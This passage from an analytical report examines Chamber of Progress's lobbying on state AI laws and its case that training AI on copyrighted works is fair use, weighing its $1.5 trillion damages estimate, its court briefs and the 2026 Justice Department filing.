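Chamber of Progress did not estimate in any of these letters how much state laws cost companies, although that cost is central to the dispute. The New York signatories pointed out that the state had more than 2,000 AI startups, 35 of which had together raised over $17 billion. These figures show the size of the industry rather than the cost of the bill, and few startups train models on the scale that the RAISE Act targeted.

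Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that companies operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's law. This supports the complaint that one state can regulate the whole country. But it also suggests that many state laws differ without conflicting, since a company that follows the strictest rule will often satisfy the others. Public Citizen's 200 laws cover such different subjects that few companies would have to comply with most of them.

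Some conflicts between state AI laws and open models are real. Open-source licenses are normally permanent so that people can safely build on the software, but California's AI Transparency Act has provisions on revoking licenses. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in objecting that the two are incompatible. An open-model developer could not resolve the conflict by being more careful or hiring more lawyers. The coalition asked California for targeted amendments.

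## Its case for treating AI training as fair use

On copyright, Chamber of Progress first took the same position it had taken in Colorado, that existing law was good enough. It argued that developers could generally train AI models on copyrighted works without permission and that Congress did not need to intervene. In October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, it changed its position on intervention and asked the Trump administration to side with developers in court and, if that failed, to draft a bill limiting the damages copyright owners can claim.

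The argument for training without permission rests on fair use, which judges decide case by case. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or meaning, does better on the first factor, but a defendant can win on that factor and still lose overall.

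A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, a sum per infringed work that requires no proof of loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To qualify, the owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, once a judge certifies that the claims are alike enough to decide together. For a developer that copied a whole library, certification can turn a dispute over a handful of books into one over hundreds of thousands.

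### The argument before the plan

To train a model, a developer copies works, converts them into numbers and feeds them through the model, which learns statistical patterns from them. In October 2023, Chamber of Progress told the US Copyright Office that such "intermediate copying has always been fair use" and that training sets do not disrupt the market for derivative works. It also opposed extending copyright to artistic style and said that new legislation was "not needed" (*AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO*, 2023). "Always" is too strong, since courts had accepted such copying for search engines and plagiarism detectors, but those tools did not generate novels or songs.

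In June 2024 the group took its argument to the public in a campaign called Generate and Create. The campaign's website, Generate & Create, argues that all art responds to earlier art, that AI makes art cheaper to produce, and that the major studios and labels should not be the only ones with access to AI tools. The group used Midjourney to make the campaign's mascot, Arty Fish, and the music generator Suno to make the campaign's song. By October 2025, Midjourney and Suno were both partners of the group and defendants in copyright suits.

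The campaign promised to defend "established" fair use protections for AI training. The copyright blog Illusion of More objected that these protections were not established, because courts decide fair use on the facts of each case, and that nobody was trying to repeal fair use. The criticism was reasonable in 2024, when no American court had yet decided whether training a generative model was fair use.

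In October 2024, more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against unlicensed training. Adam Eisgrau, who led Chamber of Progress' copyright work, replied in *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that many cases were already before the courts. He opposed a licensing regime as a "premature intervention," though the group itself wanted an intervention a year later.

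### The October 2025 filing

Two California rulings in June 2025 help explain the change. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then faced a class action over the piracy, which it agreed in September to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the plaintiffs had not shown actual market harm, as Chris Pedigo (2025) pointed out in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*.

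The same month, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, as the Action Plan had directed. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered statutes as well as regulations, which gave lobbyists a new opportunity to raise copyright law. The notice's only mention of copyright, however, was a request that commenters not submit copyrighted material.

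Chamber of Progress responded in a letter to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. It asked for an executive order directing the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose large plaintiff classes and "heavily compounded" statutory damages in AI cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). The order would also direct the departments to support the fair use argument. The letter suggested that damages that large would violate the due process clause, Dayen reported. As a fallback, it asked the White House to draft a bill for 2026 limiting damages under both the Copyright Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works.

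The group argued that the size of the possible damages forces developers to settle before the courts can resolve the legal questions. Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic's $1.5 billiton settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025) quotes its complaint that "justifiable fear of legal action" was determining licensing and litigation. In its letter, the group said Congress had designed statutory damages half a century earlier for "discrete acts", whereas a developer may copy millions of works at once. It also warned that DMCA damages, though only $200 to $2,500, apply to each act of circumvention, so downloading the same song repeatedly increases the total.

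This argument has some merit. A defendant with a good legal case may still settle if losing would bankrupt it, which prevents an appeals court from ruling. But Anthropic is an awkward example, because it had already won on training and settled over the piracy, where its case was much weaker.

### The $1.5 trillion estimate

The letter estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion under the Copyright Act, and called this "an existential risk". Dayen does not say how the group reached the figure, but it equals the maximum damages of $150,000 per work for 10 million works. That number is plausible, since Anthropic alone had downloaded millions of pirated books, and Complete Music Update put Anthropic's theoretical exposure at more than a trillion dollars.

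The assumed award of $150,000 per work is much less plausible. Damages for 10 million works would reach $1.5 trillion only if every owner were eligible, every infringement were willful and every award were the maximum. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the total would be $7.5 billion.

Anthropic's settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. It excluded many of the files Anthropic had downloaded because they were duplicates or lacked a timely copyright registration. At the maximum statutory damages, 500,000 works would have cost $75 billion rather than a trillion, and Anthropic paid 2% of that. Ten million works at Anthropic's price would cost $30 billion, which the largest developers could pay, particularly if they shared the cost.

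The group could correctly reply that the maximum matters even if nobody pays it, because it strengthens the plaintiffs' position in negotiations. The $1.5 trillion figure is therefore a reasonable description of the worst case, but a poor estimate of what AI companies are likely to owe.

### The critics and the group's answers

Chamber of Progress was unusual in wanting the administration to act. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, reported that commenters who disagreed about fair use still agreed that the courts should decide it. At least one organization wanted a more "hands-on approach", a description that fits Chamber of Progress.

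Pedigo, who works for the publishers' trade association Digital Content Next, argued that Chamber of Progress was asking for a "blank check". If the law were on the developers' side, he wrote, they would not need the president. The group's point about forced settlements is a decent answer to this. Pedigo overstated the request when he described it as a White House declaration that all training is lawful. The group wanted the government to argue for fair use in court, where a judge could disagree. He contrasted the group with Microsoft, which had reportedly told publishers that they deserved to be paid, but Microsoft is defending unlicensed training as fair use in the New York litigation.

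Cory Doctorow, a writer who has long worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told *The American Prospect*'s Dayen that the lawsuits combine two theories. He rejected the first, that copying works temporarily to analyze them is infringement, but called the second, that pirating e-books is infringement, "obviously right". He accused Chamber of Progress of trying to conflate the two. Dayen added that the group's argument about outdated damages seemed to reward companies for infringing on a large scale.

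The group gave its fullest answer on piracy in August 2026, in a joint brief with EFF, whose lawyers signed it. Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) supported the defendants in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a case that book authors brought in California. They argued that fair use cannot depend on where a copy came from, because the doctrine exists to excuse some copying that the owner did not authorize. They gave the example of an undercover reporter who lies to get a politician's private papers, and argued that the public should not lose the story because of the lie.

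Chamber of Progress also warned that a rule about the source of training data could apply to researchers who had no part in compiling it. At least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that inevitably includes copyrighted material.

This argument is strong for web archives but weaker for pirated books. The reporter could not have bought the politician's papers, but Anthropic could have bought the books, and later did buy many of them. The brief is right that Alsup did not base his decision on a general rule against training on pirated copies, but he did rule against Anthropic over its pirated library.

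The Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI, told OSTP that copyright hinders AI no more than the price of electricity does. It said that dozens of licensing deals already existed, and that full-time authors' median income from writing had fallen to just over $20,000. The comparison with electricity assumes that developers have to pay to train on copyrighted work, which is the point in dispute. The licensing deals are more useful, as evidence that licensing is practical.

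EFF and Chamber of Progress replied in their brief that licensing "does not scale", a phrase from the law professor Matthew Sag. Common Crawl holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data, many owners would be impossible to find, and only a few companies could afford the deals. However, the Guild is mainly concerned with professional work and does not ask developers to license the whole internet. A publisher can license thousands of books in one contract, so the Guild seems to have the stronger argument on books, although the cost would still favor large developers.

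The hardest disagreement is about competition. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria suggested that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with new works, even if none of them copied an existing one, a theory lawyers call "market dilution". The August brief replies that copyright protects authors only from copying. If readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, she has no copyright claim unless the new books are substantially similar to hers. The brief also cites the novelist Naomi Novik, who learned to write through fan fiction and then published fantasy novels that competed with the books she had learned from.

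The principle is sound, but Novik's example does not account for scale. A novelist publishes a book every year or two, while a model can produce thousands in a day. EFF and Chamber of Progress say that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether new technology requires new law. That is a respectable view, but Chamber of Progress told the Copyright Office in 2023 that no new law was needed.

### The courts in 2026

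Chamber of Progress filed at least two other briefs that year. In April it joined the startup advocacy group Engine in supporting Anthropic against music publishers who object to Claude's use of song lyrics, according to Constantine Cannon (2026), the law firm that filed the brief. The musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. joined its autumn brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the consolidated New York case.

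The New York case includes claims by The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors. Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Chamber of Progress counted 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 supporting the defendants and eight supporting neither side. Kang (2026), who works for Authors Alliance, which supports the defendants, used Chamber of Progress's guide to the briefs in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* and called the guide helpful. According to Sag in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Stein's decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

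AI developers lost one case in the meantime. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a rival legal search tool on them. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times explained in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), and Third Circuit rulings do not bind judges in New York or California. So the decision disproves the claim that all AI training is fair use, but leaves open the main question of whether training chatbots is fair use.

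### What the administration did

The administration did some of what Chamber of Progress had asked, though not in the way it had asked. In its March 2026 framework for Congress, the White House took the view that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law, but it left the question to the courts rather than asking Congress to write this view into law. According to a later Justice Department summary, the White House encouraged Congress to consider helping owners license their works collectively, without addressing when a developer needs a license. The summary does not mention a limit on statutory damages, which the group had wanted Congress to pass.

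On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York case, arguing that training is fair use. Claims Journal (2026) reported that this was apparently the first time the US government had taken a position in the AI training cases. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag explained that a statement of interest is the government's equivalent of an outside brief, which a judge is free to ignore, but called the filing a "huge victory" for the industry.

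Much of the statement resembles the group's own case. According to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026), the department called training highly transformative and market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory. It also argued that only the largest companies could afford licensing fees. Its claim that the fees would subsidize "old mainstream media companies", reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), sounds more like Trump than a center-left trade group. The department was more cautious about model outputs. It conceded that a use may not be transformative if the model reconstructs and distributes an original work, as Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* noted.

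A spokesman for The New York Times said the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they had stolen (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026).

The group's more specific requests were less successful. The statement focuses on whether training is fair use, and neither Albanese nor Sag mentions any argument in it about class certification or the size of damages. The department filed it under an existing statute that lets it represent the government's interests in any lawsuit, so it did not need an executive order. There was probably no coordinated order behind the filing, because Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised the Patent and Trademark Office. That office is part of the Commerce Department, which the group had wanted involved.

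The group may also deserve little credit for the statement. Trump had sided with the developers on the day of the Action Plan, three months before the letter to Kratsios, and CCIA also made the fair use argument to OSTP. Class certification would be a better test of the group's influence because its request there was more distinctive. As of late November 2026, Stein had not certified the proposed class of book authors, so the department could still oppose it.
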